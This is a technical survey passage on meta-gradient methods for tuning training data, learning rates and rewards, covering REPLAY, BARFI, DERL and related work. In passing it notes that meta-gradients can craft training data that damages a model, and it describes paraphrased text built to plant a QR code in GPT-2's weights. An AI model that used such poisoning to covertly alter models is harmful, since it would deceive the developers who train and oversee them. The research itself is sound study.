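Storing fewer states does not make training less chaotic. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the meta-gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization, largely as one would expect from the work of Metz and colleagues. They therefore changed the training routine until its result varied smoothly with its settings, a property they call metasmoothness.

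Let f(z) be the final score of a model trained with settings z. Pick a direction v and a small distance h, and estimate the slope in that direction by

Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h

The metasmoothness measure is the rate at which this slope changes:

S = |Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h

A low value of S means that the slope is about the same a short distance away, so a step along the gradient is likely to have the effect the gradient predicts. Measuring S requires three training runs and no meta-gradient, so it takes little compute and isn't affected by numerical errors in the backward pass.

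In practice, they measured smoothness using the trained weights instead of the score. Each weight counts as 1 if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and as −1 if it doesn't. The measure averages these values, counting each in proportion to how far the weight moves between the first and third runs, so a perfectly smooth routine gets 1. Suppose one weight goes from 0.30 to 0.32 to 0.34, and another from 0.50 to 0.53 to 0.49. The first counts as 1 and moves a net 0.04, and the second counts as −1 and moves a net 0.01, so the result is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.05 = 0.6.

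They tried different designs for an image classifier, using changes to the pixels of 1,000 training images as the settings. Standard designs were not metasmooth. Several changes helped:

- making the network wider;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals within each batch, before the activation functions instead of after them;
- scaling down the output of the last layer.

The batch size also mattered. They trained language models with the optimizer Adam, which divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without bound as v approaches zero, so they added a small constant under the square root to prevent this. They had to choose the constant and the learning rate together, because a much larger constant made training less smooth again.

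The smoothest designs were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and smoothness strongly predicted how far gradient steps could move the validation loss. This supports the reply, but it is also consistent with the objection, because Metz and colleagues list choosing a well-behaved system among their remedies and recommend gradients when the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are small. The two papers differ less on the mathematics than on how often a designer can change the system.

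### Choosing data and learning rates

Metagradient descent is an outer loop that follows the meta-gradients from REPLAY. Engstrom and colleagues used it mainly to decide how many copies of each example to include in the training data. A count is a whole number and has no derivative, so they chose one update late in training and added every example to its loss with a weight of zero. This doesn't change training, but the derivative of the final loss with respect to each weight estimates whether a little more of that example would lower the final loss. The outer loop then picks examples at random and adds or removes a copy of each, depending on the sign of its derivative.

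DataComp is a competition to select the best training data for a model that matches images with text. Entrants choose examples from a fixed pool, which held 12.8 million in this case. The model is then trained on those examples with the organizers' procedure and scored on 38 tests. Metagradient descent beat the previous best method by about as much as that method had beaten randomly chosen data.

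The second test was to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. LESS is an earlier method for selecting data.

| Training data | BBH (reasoning) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| All 270,679 examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected with LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected with metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The MMLU gain over training on all the data is about 240 more correct answers out of 18,721 test questions. The BBH gain is only about 14 out of 920, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

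These results are weaker evidence for differentiating a complete run than they first appear. In DataComp, the extra term entered at update 2,800 of 3,125, so the backward pass covered only the last tenth of training. In the Gemma experiments, the term entered 150 updates before the end. The method assumed that an example useful late in training would also be useful earlier. This assumption worked well for data, but it would work less well for an exploration bonus, which matters most at the start.

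The learning-rate experiment did span a whole run. The researchers began with a constant learning rate for an image classifier and used metagradient descent to adjust the rate at evenly spaced points in training. After 50 outer steps, the schedule performed as well as the best of more than 1,000 from a grid search. But a grid search can run all its trials at once, while metagradient descent has to take its steps in sequence. Engstrom and colleagues do not recommend the method for a handful of settings that people already know how to tune. They also showed that the same gradients can be used to produce training data that damages a model.

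The Gemma experiments showed signs of overfitting. The outer loop adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on just 57 target examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. As it ran, the gap between the loss on these examples and the loss on separate validation examples widened, and past a certain point further steps could make the selection worse. To counter this, the researchers used a random part of the target set at each step and stopped at a step that did well on validation examples. Reward parameters would carry the same risk, since a network with a million weights could easily fit the peculiarities of a few test tasks.

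### Longer runs

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) tested whether the derivatives stay accurate over a full pretraining run. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and used a method from *MAGIC* (2025) to predict from the meta-gradient how removing certain training examples would change the model. They then removed examples, retrained, and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. A score of 1 means the method ranked the effects perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

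In a run of 30,518 updates on a model with 86 million parameters, the running gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per update. A 32-bit number overflows at about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A gradient that started at 1 and grew by 0.5 percent per update would reach that limit after about 17,800 updates, leaving the earliest 42 percent of the run without usable derivatives. In the actual run, 44.7 percent of the scores were not finite numbers, which is close to this estimate.

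Clipping the gradient during the backward pass made every score finite, but the predictions were still close to chance, at 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Each comparison used only 12 retrained models, so it could have missed a weak relationship, but the result is what we would expect if the gradient had lost its direction as well as its scale. Adding more damping to the optimizer did not fix the full-run derivative either, and strong damping stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

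Short windows worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, four windows of 100 updates scored between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, one setup with 400 updates scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause. The useful length evidently depends on the training setup, so a designer has to check it by retraining.

Lee and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual blocks of training text did not carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer. The correlation was never above 0.09, though patterns across whole categories of data did carry over. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse what the outer loop has learned. A reward parameter acts on every update, so its effect may be more like a category's than a single block's, but the experiment did not test settings of this kind.

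### What has been tried with rewards

Engstrom and colleagues tuned data and learning rates, not rewards. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to differentiate through a complete reinforcement learning run to adjust its reward function, though several projects come close.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, differentiated through the training of reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. The outer loop gave each of 155,577 comparisons a weight, so that spam and careless judgments would count for less. When the target was science, mathematics and coding questions, the weights reduced the loss on unseen comparisons by 15 percent. The researchers differentiated through either the complete run or a tenth or twentieth of it at a time, and found that very short segments did much worse. They also developed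 a version that computes the weights from a fixed numerical description of each comparison, which leaves far fewer numbers to learn and extends to new data. The outcome measure was the accuracy of the reward model itself, and they did not train a policy on the reward and differentiate through that training.

In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) differentiated through the training of a robot's policy to decide which demonstrations people should record next. The robot learned by imitating the demonstrations, so there was no reward to adjust. The researchers measured the outcome by the policy's prediction error on a small set of target demonstrations, because measuring its success rate would have required many expensive trials.

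Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, use the meta-gradient itself as a reward. One language model, the generator, writes training texts, and a second model trains on them for up to 96 updates. The generator's reward for each text is the derivative of the second model's final score with respect to that text's weight. In one experiment, the generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases left a scannable QR code in GPT-2's weights. In a smaller version, the generator had to draw the number 67. Differentiating through all 96 updates produced a perfect image on the second attempt, while windows of eight updates or one did not. Thrush and colleagues differentiate only through the second model's supervised training, and the generator learns by an ordinary policy-gradient method.

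Two other papers learn reward parameters without unrolling training. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for the best reward under restrictive assumptions, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) works with the optimal policy for each reward instead of the path training took to reach it.

Applying REPLAY to a reward would raise a difficulty that none of these projects faced. The program could record the agent's experience and rebuild every update from it without playing the game again, but with the experience fixed, the backward pass would give only the direct part of the derivative. The program would have to add the sampling correction for every batch in the run, and in Vuorio and colleagues' bandit, the corrected derivative was already extremely noisy after 79 updates.

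## Correcting a designer's flawed reward

If inner training converges, the meta-gradient doesn't depend on the path training took. The end point satisfies an equation, and differentiating that equation shows how the trained policy changes with the reward. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to address a common problem, in which a designer has a task reward that measures success but is too rare to learn from, and adds hand-written hints that may be wrong. Its method, BARFI (Behavior Alignment Reward Function's Implicit optimization), learns how to combine the task reward and the hints.

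### Hints that cannot mislead

The standard example of a flawed shaping reward comes from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent on a bicycle for making progress toward a goal. The agent rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly (described in Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

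F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the potentials of the intermediate states cancel over a whole trajectory, leaving only γ^T Φ(s(T)) − Φ(s(0)). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, and the final term vanishes in an endless run with discounting. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The hint then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

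Suppose the warehouse robot's potential is the number of parcels on the shelves. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 for shelving a parcel and loses 1 for taking it down, so taking a parcel down and putting it back earns nothing overall.

The guarantee limits how a potential can affect learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. For policy gradients, Gupta and colleagues proved that it doesn't change the average update. The shaping rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s(t)), which acts as a baseline and can make the gradient estimate more or less noisy.

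### What each level learns

BARFI gives up the guarantee in return for a more flexible reward:

r(s,a) = η₁(s,a) + η₂(s) × task reward + η₃(s) × hint

The inner loop trains the policy on this learned reward with a policy-gradient method. The outer loop adjusts η to increase the average return under the task reward alone. It can lower η₃ to zero where the hint is useless, or make it negative where the hint is harmful. Hu, Wang and colleagues' earlier method learned only how much weight to give the hint, while BARFI can also reweight the task reward and add a reward of its own.

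Many settings of η lead to equally good policies, including settings that ignore the hint. BARFI also learns the discount factor used in inner training and penalizes high values, to favor rewards that an agent can learn from quickly. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later is worth about 0.001. An agent can therefore do well with a low discount factor only if the learned reward comes soon after a good action.

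### Differentiating the end point

With a single policy parameter, let g(θ, η) be the slope of the learned objective. Training stops changing the policy at θ*, where the slope is zero. This holds for every η, so a small change in η must leave the slope at zero:

∂g/∂θ × dθ*/dη + ∂g/∂η = 0

Rearranging gives

dθ*/dη = −(∂g/∂η) / (∂g/∂θ)

The numerator measures how hard the change in reward pushes the policy, and the denominator measures how strongly the curvature of the objective resists.

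Suppose the task reward is −½(θ−2)², which is highest at 2, and a misleading hint, −½θ², pulls the policy toward 0. The hint has weight η, so

g = (2−θ) − ηθ

which is zero at θ* = 2/(1+η). With η = 1, training ends at θ* = 1, halfway between the two goals. There ∂g/∂η = −1 and ∂g/∂θ = −2, so dθ*/dη = −0.5. The slope of the task reward at θ = 1 is 1, which makes the meta-gradient −0.5. The outer loop therefore reduces the weight of the hint, and it settles at η = 0, where the policy ends at 2.

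With many weights, the curvature becomes a matrix H, the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every policy weight. If the matrix A holds the rate at which the policy gradient changes with each reward parameter, then

dV/dη = −∇V × H⁻¹ × A

Inverting H directly is impractical for a neural network. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of a geometric series:

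−H⁻¹ ≈ c[I + (I + cH) + (I + cH)² + …]

Automatic differentiation can apply each term to ∇V without forming H. The matrix I + cH is also the factor ∂h/∂s for one gradient step of size c, so using a few terms is like unrolling a few updates that all take place at the end point. The method doesn't have to store the training path.

However, a short series may be a poor approximation. Gupta and colleagues used c = 0.0005 and six terms in three of the four environments. In a direction where the curvature has size 1, the sum is 0.003 instead of 1, and it reaches 95 percent of the correct value only where the curvature is nearly 800. Unless the learned objective was that sharply curved, BARFI's updates pointed in nearly the same direction as ∇V × A, the product that LIRPG gets from a single policy update.

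### Assumptions that deep reinforcement learning breaks

Implicit differentiation requires a smooth problem, a unique and stable optimum, and an invertible Hessian. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) ensure the last two conditions by assuming that every update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two starting points by at least a fixed factor. All runs then end at the same point, and derivatives cannot explode as they do in chaotic training.

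Deep reinforcement learning violates all three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** Common network units have a kink at zero, and PPO clips its objective. The best policy can also stay the same over a range of rewards and then switch abruptly, as Gupta and colleagues point out.
- **A unique optimum.** Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so runs with different random seeds can settle on different policies. Earlier methods often avoided this difficulty by assumption. Of the six that *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* lists, one assumes a unique optimum and four assume a finite number of situations and actions.
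- **An invertible Hessian.** In a network of rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. The objective is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse.

Training may not even have an end point. In the two-button example, training on a reward for the left button keeps raising θ forever, because the slope p(1−p) is never zero. Adding a bonus for randomness fixes this. If the left button's reward is η higher than the right's, and the bonus is τ times the policy's entropy, training ends at θ* = η/τ, and its derivative with respect to η is 1/τ.

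*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* uses the general version of this result. With an entropy bonus, the ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected return including later bonuses. This formula gives the derivative without inverting a Hessian or assuming a unique optimum. The remaining error depends on how closely the network can represent the ideal policy.

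Gupta and colleagues instead recommend either an entropy bonus or a penalty on large policy weights, although their best settings for one environment, MountainCar, used no weight penalty. They also didn't train the policy to convergence. After a warm-up phase, they made at most 15 policy updates before each reward update, starting from the previous policy and using a single recorded episode for each policy update. They argue that a small change in the reward only slightly changes the policy that training would converge to, so a few updates are enough to keep up. This is plausible for a smooth problem, but it isn't guaranteed when a small change in the reward can abruptly change which policy is best.

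Because inner training uses only recorded episodes, BARFI also leaves out the sampling correction, as LIRPG does.

### Helpful and misleading hints

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The helpful hint gave 5 points whenever the agent's action matched that of a good hand-tuned controller and took away 1 point otherwise. The misleading hint reversed the signs. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the task reward is 1 for reaching the top. One hint rewarded pushing in the direction of motion, which is a good strategy. The other rewarded speed, which is only partly helpful. The scores below are average task returns:

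| Training reward | CartPole, helpful hint | CartPole, misleading hint | MountainCar, helpful hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Task reward plus hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Task reward plus hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did well in all four cases. Simply adding the hint worked slightly better than BARFI when the CartPole hint was good, but failed completely when the hint was bad.

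The potential-based scores for CartPole look reversed because the hints depended on the agent's action, while the guarantee covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. The shaping rewards in the return cancel except for one term, minus the potential of the action just taken. This reversed the helpful hint, so copying the controller lowered the return by 5 points and ignoring it raised the return by 1. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that an agent has to add an action's potential back when it chooses what to do. Gupta and colleagues' version had no such correction, so its CartPole scores are not evidence against potential-based shaping as Ng and colleagues defined it.

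The speed hint provides the best evidence for BARFI. Speed is part of the state, so using it as a potential should give the same average update as the task reward alone. The score of 0.00 suggests that the agent couldn't learn from the task reward without help. BARFI reached 0.90, so it evidently found a useful way to combine the two rewards. The CartPole comparison doesn't include a run on the task reward alone, so the score of 475.5 shows that BARFI can recover from a bad hint, but not that it does better than deleting the hint.

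Gupta and colleagues also examined the weights that BARFI learned. In a small grid world, the agent received 100 points for reaching a goal, which ended the episode, and a hint of 50 points every time it entered the center. With a discount of 0.99 and no time limit, returning to the center every other step would be worth about 2,500 points. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards circled the center and failed to solve the task. BARFI learned a negative weight for this hint, which turned the bonus into a penalty. Another hint was wrong near the start and right near the goal, and BARFI learned weights that canceled the wrong part.

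The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The task reward was for moving forward, and the hint penalized using too much torque. With the usual penalty, every method appeared to learn. With a penalty four times as large, only BARFI and a version that unrolled training made progress. But BARFI learned only two reward parameters, the weight of the penalty and a constant added to every reward. A designer could probably have found a good weight with a few training runs. The experiment shows that the method can handle a neural-network policy with continuous actions, but it doesn't test a large reward network.

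### What the task reward has to get right

In all of these experiments, the outer loop relies on the task reward to rank policies correctly. The task reward doesn't also have to guide the agent's learning, because the hints can do that. But as in LIRPG, the outer loop gets no signal if the agent never earns any task reward. During the warm-up phase, BARFI collects data with a policy trained on the task reward plus the hint, so a bad enough hint could keep the agent from ever reaching a distant goal.

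The final scores use the same task reward, so the experiments test whether BARFI can align a flawed hint with that reward. They do not test whether the task reward matches what the designer wants.

Theoretical work on this two-level problem also relies on the task reward. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) proposes learning an extra reward when the original is sparse or "partially incorrect", but it still evaluates the policy in the original environment. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the original reward in the outer loop. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a validation score instead, so that the shaped reward produces policies that work beyond their training environments.

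There is no proof that BARFI's learned reward keeps the best policy unchanged. In a review that doesn't cover the whole field, Bahrpeyma found no method that both chooses an added reward by its measured effect on the task and preserves the best policy exactly. An outer loop could do both by learning a potential. For a plain policy-gradient agent, however, a potential doesn't change the average update, so the outer loop would have nothing to improve on average. A learned potential would be more useful for Q-learning, where it acts as a starting guess.

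### Unrolling a run that converges

Gupta and colleagues' unrolled version of BARFI doesn't assume convergence, but its memory use grows with the number of policy updates. The derivative computed by unrolling can also become less accurate before it improves, even when training converges smoothly. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling*.

The misleading hint that pulls θ toward 0 shows how this happens. Suppose training starts at θ = −4 with η = 1 and a step size of 0.05. Each update reduces the distance to the end point, θ* = 1, by 10 percent. The derivative of θ with respect to η starts at 0 and follows the forward recurrence

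Z(t+1) = 0.9 Z(t) − 0.05 θ(t)

It should end at −0.5, but after eight updates it is +0.67, so the error has grown from 0.5 to 1.17. The sign isn't right until the 26th update, when the policy has covered more than 93 percent of the distance.

Mehmood and colleagues explain the growth with an upper bound. If each update shrinks distances by at least a factor ρ, the error in the derivative after k updates is at most

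ρ^k × E + k × ρ^(k−1) × Γ × D

Here E is the initial error in the derivative, D is the policy's initial distance from the end point, and Γ measures how much the derivatives of the update change as the policy moves. The factor k × ρ^(k−1) rises and then falls, peaking after about 10 updates when ρ = 0.9 and after about 1,000 when ρ = 0.999. The growth isn't inevitable, since Γ was zero in the earlier example with two updates, where both derivatives of the update were 0.5 everywhere.

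For gradient descent on quadratic problems, Scieur and colleagues found that the step size with the fastest long-run convergence can cause a long initial period of growing error. A smaller step avoids this but slows training.

The bound also suggests two remedies. One is to leave the early updates out of the derivative, because they happen while the policy is far from the end point. The other is a warm start, which begins each inner training run from the policy that the previous one produced and so makes D small. BARFI does this already. The table compares the options in the example after 20 updates:

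| Method | Derivative of θ with respect to η |
|---|---|
| Unrolling all 20 updates from θ = −4 | +0.24 |
| Unrolling only the last five | −0.04 |
| Implicit formula at the unfinished policy | −0.20 |
| Unrolling all 20 after a warm start from the solution for η = 1.1 | −0.43 |
| Exact value at the end point | −0.50 |

Mehmood and colleagues tested the first remedy, truncation, on least-squares problems with 2 to 40 unknowns. They kept the total computation fixed and assumed that differentiating through an update takes three times as much computation as the update itself. Under that assumption, 500 updates that are all differentiated take as much computation as 800 updates with only the last 400 differentiated. Leaving the most updates undifferentiated worked best on the slowest problems, while leaving out fewer worked better on faster ones. With a small step size, truncation brought no benefit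 because the error hardly grew even without it.

However, the slowest runs were far from finished. With 40 unknowns, ρ was about 0.9997, so reducing the distance to the solution by a factor of a thousand would take roughly 25,000 updates. The basic runs stopped at 1,000, so that result reflects unfinished training as well as the curse.

The unrolled derivative's sign is wrong only with respect to the policy that training eventually settles on. From θ = −4, the hint pulls the policy toward 0, which is initially the right direction. If training stopped after eight updates, a stronger hint would produce a better policy, so the unrolled derivative would be correct. Unrolling is therefore the right choice if the designer plans to stop early, and implicit differentiation if training will continue until the policy settles.

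This also explains why truncation helps here but caused short-horizon bias for Wu and colleagues. If every run reaches the same end point, the early updates have no lasting effect, so leaving them out loses nothing. But in deep reinforcement learning, early exploration can determine which policy the agent ends up with. Dropping the early updates then omits the reward's influence on that outcome. The implicit formula omits it too, because it describes only small movements of the optimum the agent has already reached.

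## Learning reward formulas without differentiating through training

Unrolling and implicit differentiation both need derivatives of the inner training. An outer loop can avoid these derivatives by training a policy on each candidate reward and using only the policies' final scores to choose the next candidates. This also allows the reward to be a formula or a program, whose discrete structure can't be optimized with derivatives.

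Cheng, Li and colleagues built a system of this kind, called DERL, in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which they retitled *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* in a 2026 revision. A small language model, the proposer, writes a reward formula, and a second language model, the policy, trains on that formula. The proposer then trains on the policy's success rate on validation tasks.

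### A formula made of four checks

The proposer can write formulas using only numbers, parentheses, arithmetic operators and the names of four checks. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. There, the first check, g1, is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The agent also labels each of its actions, for example as planning or exploration, and a simple text-matching rule scores whether the action fits the label. g2, g3 and g4 are the averages of these scores over the first, middle and last third of the steps.

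DERL found this formula, among others:

reward = g1 + g2 × g3/2 − g4/3

Suppose the agent completes a task in six steps, which score 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then g1 = 1, g2 = 0.5, g3 = 1 and g4 = 0, so the reward is 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. A failed run with the same step scores would earn 0.25. If the last two steps had also fitted their labels, the successful run would have earned only 0.92. The formula therefore rewards steps that fit their labels early in a run and penalizes them near the end, for no obvious reason. It still ranks every success above every failure, because a success earns at least 0.67 and a failure at most 0.5.

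### How the scores train the proposer

At each outer step, the proposer writes eight formulas, and a separate copy of the policy trains on each one. A formula's score is the share of validation tasks that its policy completes. DERL applies the score-function estimator to the proposer, with the whole formula as the action and its score as the return. To reduce noise, DERL subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation.

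In one ALFWorld run, the first eight formulas scored 0, 0, 0.850, 0.879, 0.023, 0.885, 0 and 0.895. The average is 0.44, so each of the four working formulas gets a value close to +1 and each failure gets a value close to −1. The update makes the working formulas more likely and the failures less likely, but it hardly distinguishes 0.850 from 0.895.

DERL differentiates only the log probability of the text the proposer wrote, and inner training supplies only a score. Cheng and colleagues call what the proposer learns an empirical meta-gradient, because it learns which way to shift its formulas from the results of many training runs. The term is fair for the proposer's weights, since the basic estimator follows the gradient of the average validation score. But it is misleading as a description of the reward, because the update contains no estimate of how the score would change if, for example,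 the 3 in the formula became a 4. In the revised paper, they state that DERL computes no derivative of the score with respect to the formula or the policy.

DERL's score comes from a real training run, so it already reflects how the reward affects the data the agent collects, and the effects of every clipped update and stopping rule. DERL therefore needs no sampling correction and has no truncation bias.

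### What DERL achieved

DERL has two variants. DERL-base trains every policy from the same starting point and selects a single formula. DERL-full works in rounds and starts each round from the best policy of the previous one, so the formula can change as the policy improves. In both variants, a fresh policy then trains on the selected formula or sequence of formulas, and the researchers test it once.

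The table gives success rates in percent on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. RLVMR is the best earlier method in the comparison. The policies tested on new task types had trained only on other types.

| Training reward | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
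| Average of the four checks | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL-base | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL-full | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

The validation tasks came only from the training types, so the outer loop could not have tuned the formulas to new types, which makes the ALFWorld result impressive. Over four random seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for DERL-base was 61 to 69 percent, which excludes RLVMR's score. On ScienceWorld, DERL-full doubled the success rate of DERL-base on familiar tasks but gained only about one point on new types, well within the noise. Changing the formula during training evidently helped the policy on the tasks it trained on but had little benefit on new types.

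The gains in mathematics were small. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 60.2 percent with either variant, 58.8 percent with a reward for correct answers and 55.8 percent with the average of four checks. A correct-answer reward already works well there, and carelessly adding other rewards lowers the score.

These comparisons don't show whether training the proposer helps, since trying dozens of formulas and keeping the best might work as well. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using 56 inner training runs for each method. Random search, which sampled formulas from the untrained proposer, reached a final accuracy of 76.5 percent. GPT-4o, a much larger model that saw earlier formulas and their scores but did not train on them, reached 77.2 percent. DERL-base reached 79.2 percent, and did equally well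 with half as many runs. Only DERL's formulas improved over the seven outer steps, with average test accuracy rising from 75.1 to 78.3 percent. This is good evidence that the proposer learned something useful, although the lead over random search is only about 36 of the 1,319 test questions.

There is no such comparison for ALFWorld, where the gains were largest, and the scores from the run described above give some reason for doubt. Over four outer steps, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87, but the best score, which is what matters to a designer who needs only one good formula, rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. One formula scored 0.859 the first time and 0.898 the second, so a difference of 0.003 is within the noise. The untrained proposer had already written a formula about as good as any that followed, and most of what it learned afterward was to stop writing broken ones. *Continually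 self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same pattern for a language model trained to propose research ideas, where the average reward rose but the maximum did not.

### The cost of a score

Every score requires a training run. DERL-base used 40 to 128 shortened runs per search, plus a final full one. On ALFWorld, ten outer steps with eight runs of 40 epochs each come to 3,200 epochs, equivalent to 32 full runs of 100 epochs. DERL-full got better results with less training. It spreads one full run's worth of training over all its rounds, so its search takes the equivalent of eight full runs.

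For larger models, even eight runs per update takes a lot of compute. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a proposer that suggests changes to a model's architecture and training. They estimated that 25,600 scores from real training runs, at 45 GPU-hours each, would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. They therefore had another language model predict the scores from records of past experiments. When the records stayed fixed, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance, because training had shifted the proposer toward ideas whose benefits the predictor overestimated. Periodically running the top-rated proposals and adding the results to the records largely prevented this.

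### Learning from final returns or from every reward

Learning an objective from scores alone predates DERL. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) learned a loss function in the form of a neural network that takes an agent's recent experience as input and outputs a number for the policy updates to reduce. Each outer step made 64 randomly perturbed copies of this network and trained four new agents on each. It then moved the network's weights toward the perturbations whose agents ended with the highest returns. The researchers chose this method because the final return is not an explicit function of the loss parameters.

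Over 5,000 outer steps, this adds up to 1.28 million training runs, which was feasible only because each run lasted at most about 65,000 simulated steps. An agent learns nothing from a random loss, so for the first 500 outer steps the researchers mixed in an ordinary policy-gradient loss and phased it out.

The learned loss trained simulated robots faster than PPO did, even though the agents saw no reward in most cases. In one test, the outer loop used only goals to the right of a four-legged robot, but new agents still learned to reach goals on the left. Agents trained with RL², which carries over a policy, walked the wrong way. But when a hopping robot trained for longer than the 128 updates used in the outer loop, its performance declined and then collapsed. The earlier example with two updates had the same problem. Starting inner training from partly trained policies fixed this for the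 hopping robot.

A training run can also provide more feedback than a single final return. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, treat the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives. At each step, the network takes the history of the lifetime as input and samples a reward. PPO trains it to increase the task return over the lifetime, treating the policy's updates as an unknown part of the environment. A lifetime of 4,000 steps therefore provides 4,000 sampled rewards to learn from, each followed by its own sequence of returns. Credit assignment is noisy because a reward affects those returns only through later changes in the policy. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a meta-gradient calculates that effect explicitly and can have lower variance. Their method, however, uses only first derivatives, and its memory use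 doesn't depend on how the policy learns.

They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. After 4,000 steps of training, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents with a detailed hand-written reward, even though the reward network received only whether the arm had succeeded. The learned reward was much less effective on kinds of task it had not been trained on. The outer loop used the hand-written rewards as its outcome measure, so someone still had to write them for the training tasks, and any flaw in them could carry over to the learned reward.

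### One number or a derivative for every parameter

If a reward has m adjustable numbers, measuring the slope for each of them without derivatives takes m + 1 training runs, one with the current values and one with each number changed slightly. Four weights therefore take five runs, and a network with a million weights takes a million and one. For a single run of 4,096 updates, REPLAY computes all the slopes in roughly five times the run's training steps, whatever the size of m. In a smooth and noiseless problem, the two approaches would therefore need about the same number of training steps for four weights, but REPLAY would need about 200,000 times fewer for a million. The evolved loss shows that an outer loop can make progress with much rougher estimates, but it then needs many outer steps.

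A single run of each formula is enough to tell a working one from a broken one, but noise means that small differences take many runs to measure. In the ALFWorld run, the proposer wrote two formulas more than once, and the repeated scores suggest a standard deviation of about 0.015 between identical runs. Telling apart two formulas whose true success rates differ by 0.01 would take about 18 runs of each, because the difference should be at least twice its standard error.

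Scores are nevertheless more reliable than plain differentiation when inner training is long and unstable, or when a reward works only by changing what the agent tries, like the bonus for opening a door. They also work for large changes, such as replacing a sum with a product, whose effects a local slope can't predict. Derivatives are better for a reward network with many weights and short, smooth inner training. The evidence on when each method is better is mostly indirect, and Pappalardo and colleagues left a quantitative comparison of their method with meta-gradients to future work.

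A middle course is to record more about each run than its final score. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) had a language-model agent write reward code. After each trial, the agent received the score, a curve showing how each term of the reward changed during training, and the error message if the code failed. A curve that stays at zero, for instance, suggests that the policy never earned that term. On ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, with 128 trials each, the agent reached an average success rate of 92 percent, compared with 79 percent for the best of five methods that followed a fixed search procedure. On every task, removing these records lowered performance more than removing the agent's own notes. The records helped most on tasks with sparse feedback, such as running a power grid, and made little difference for traffic signals, where the score reflects delays at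 every step.

### What a readable formula reveals

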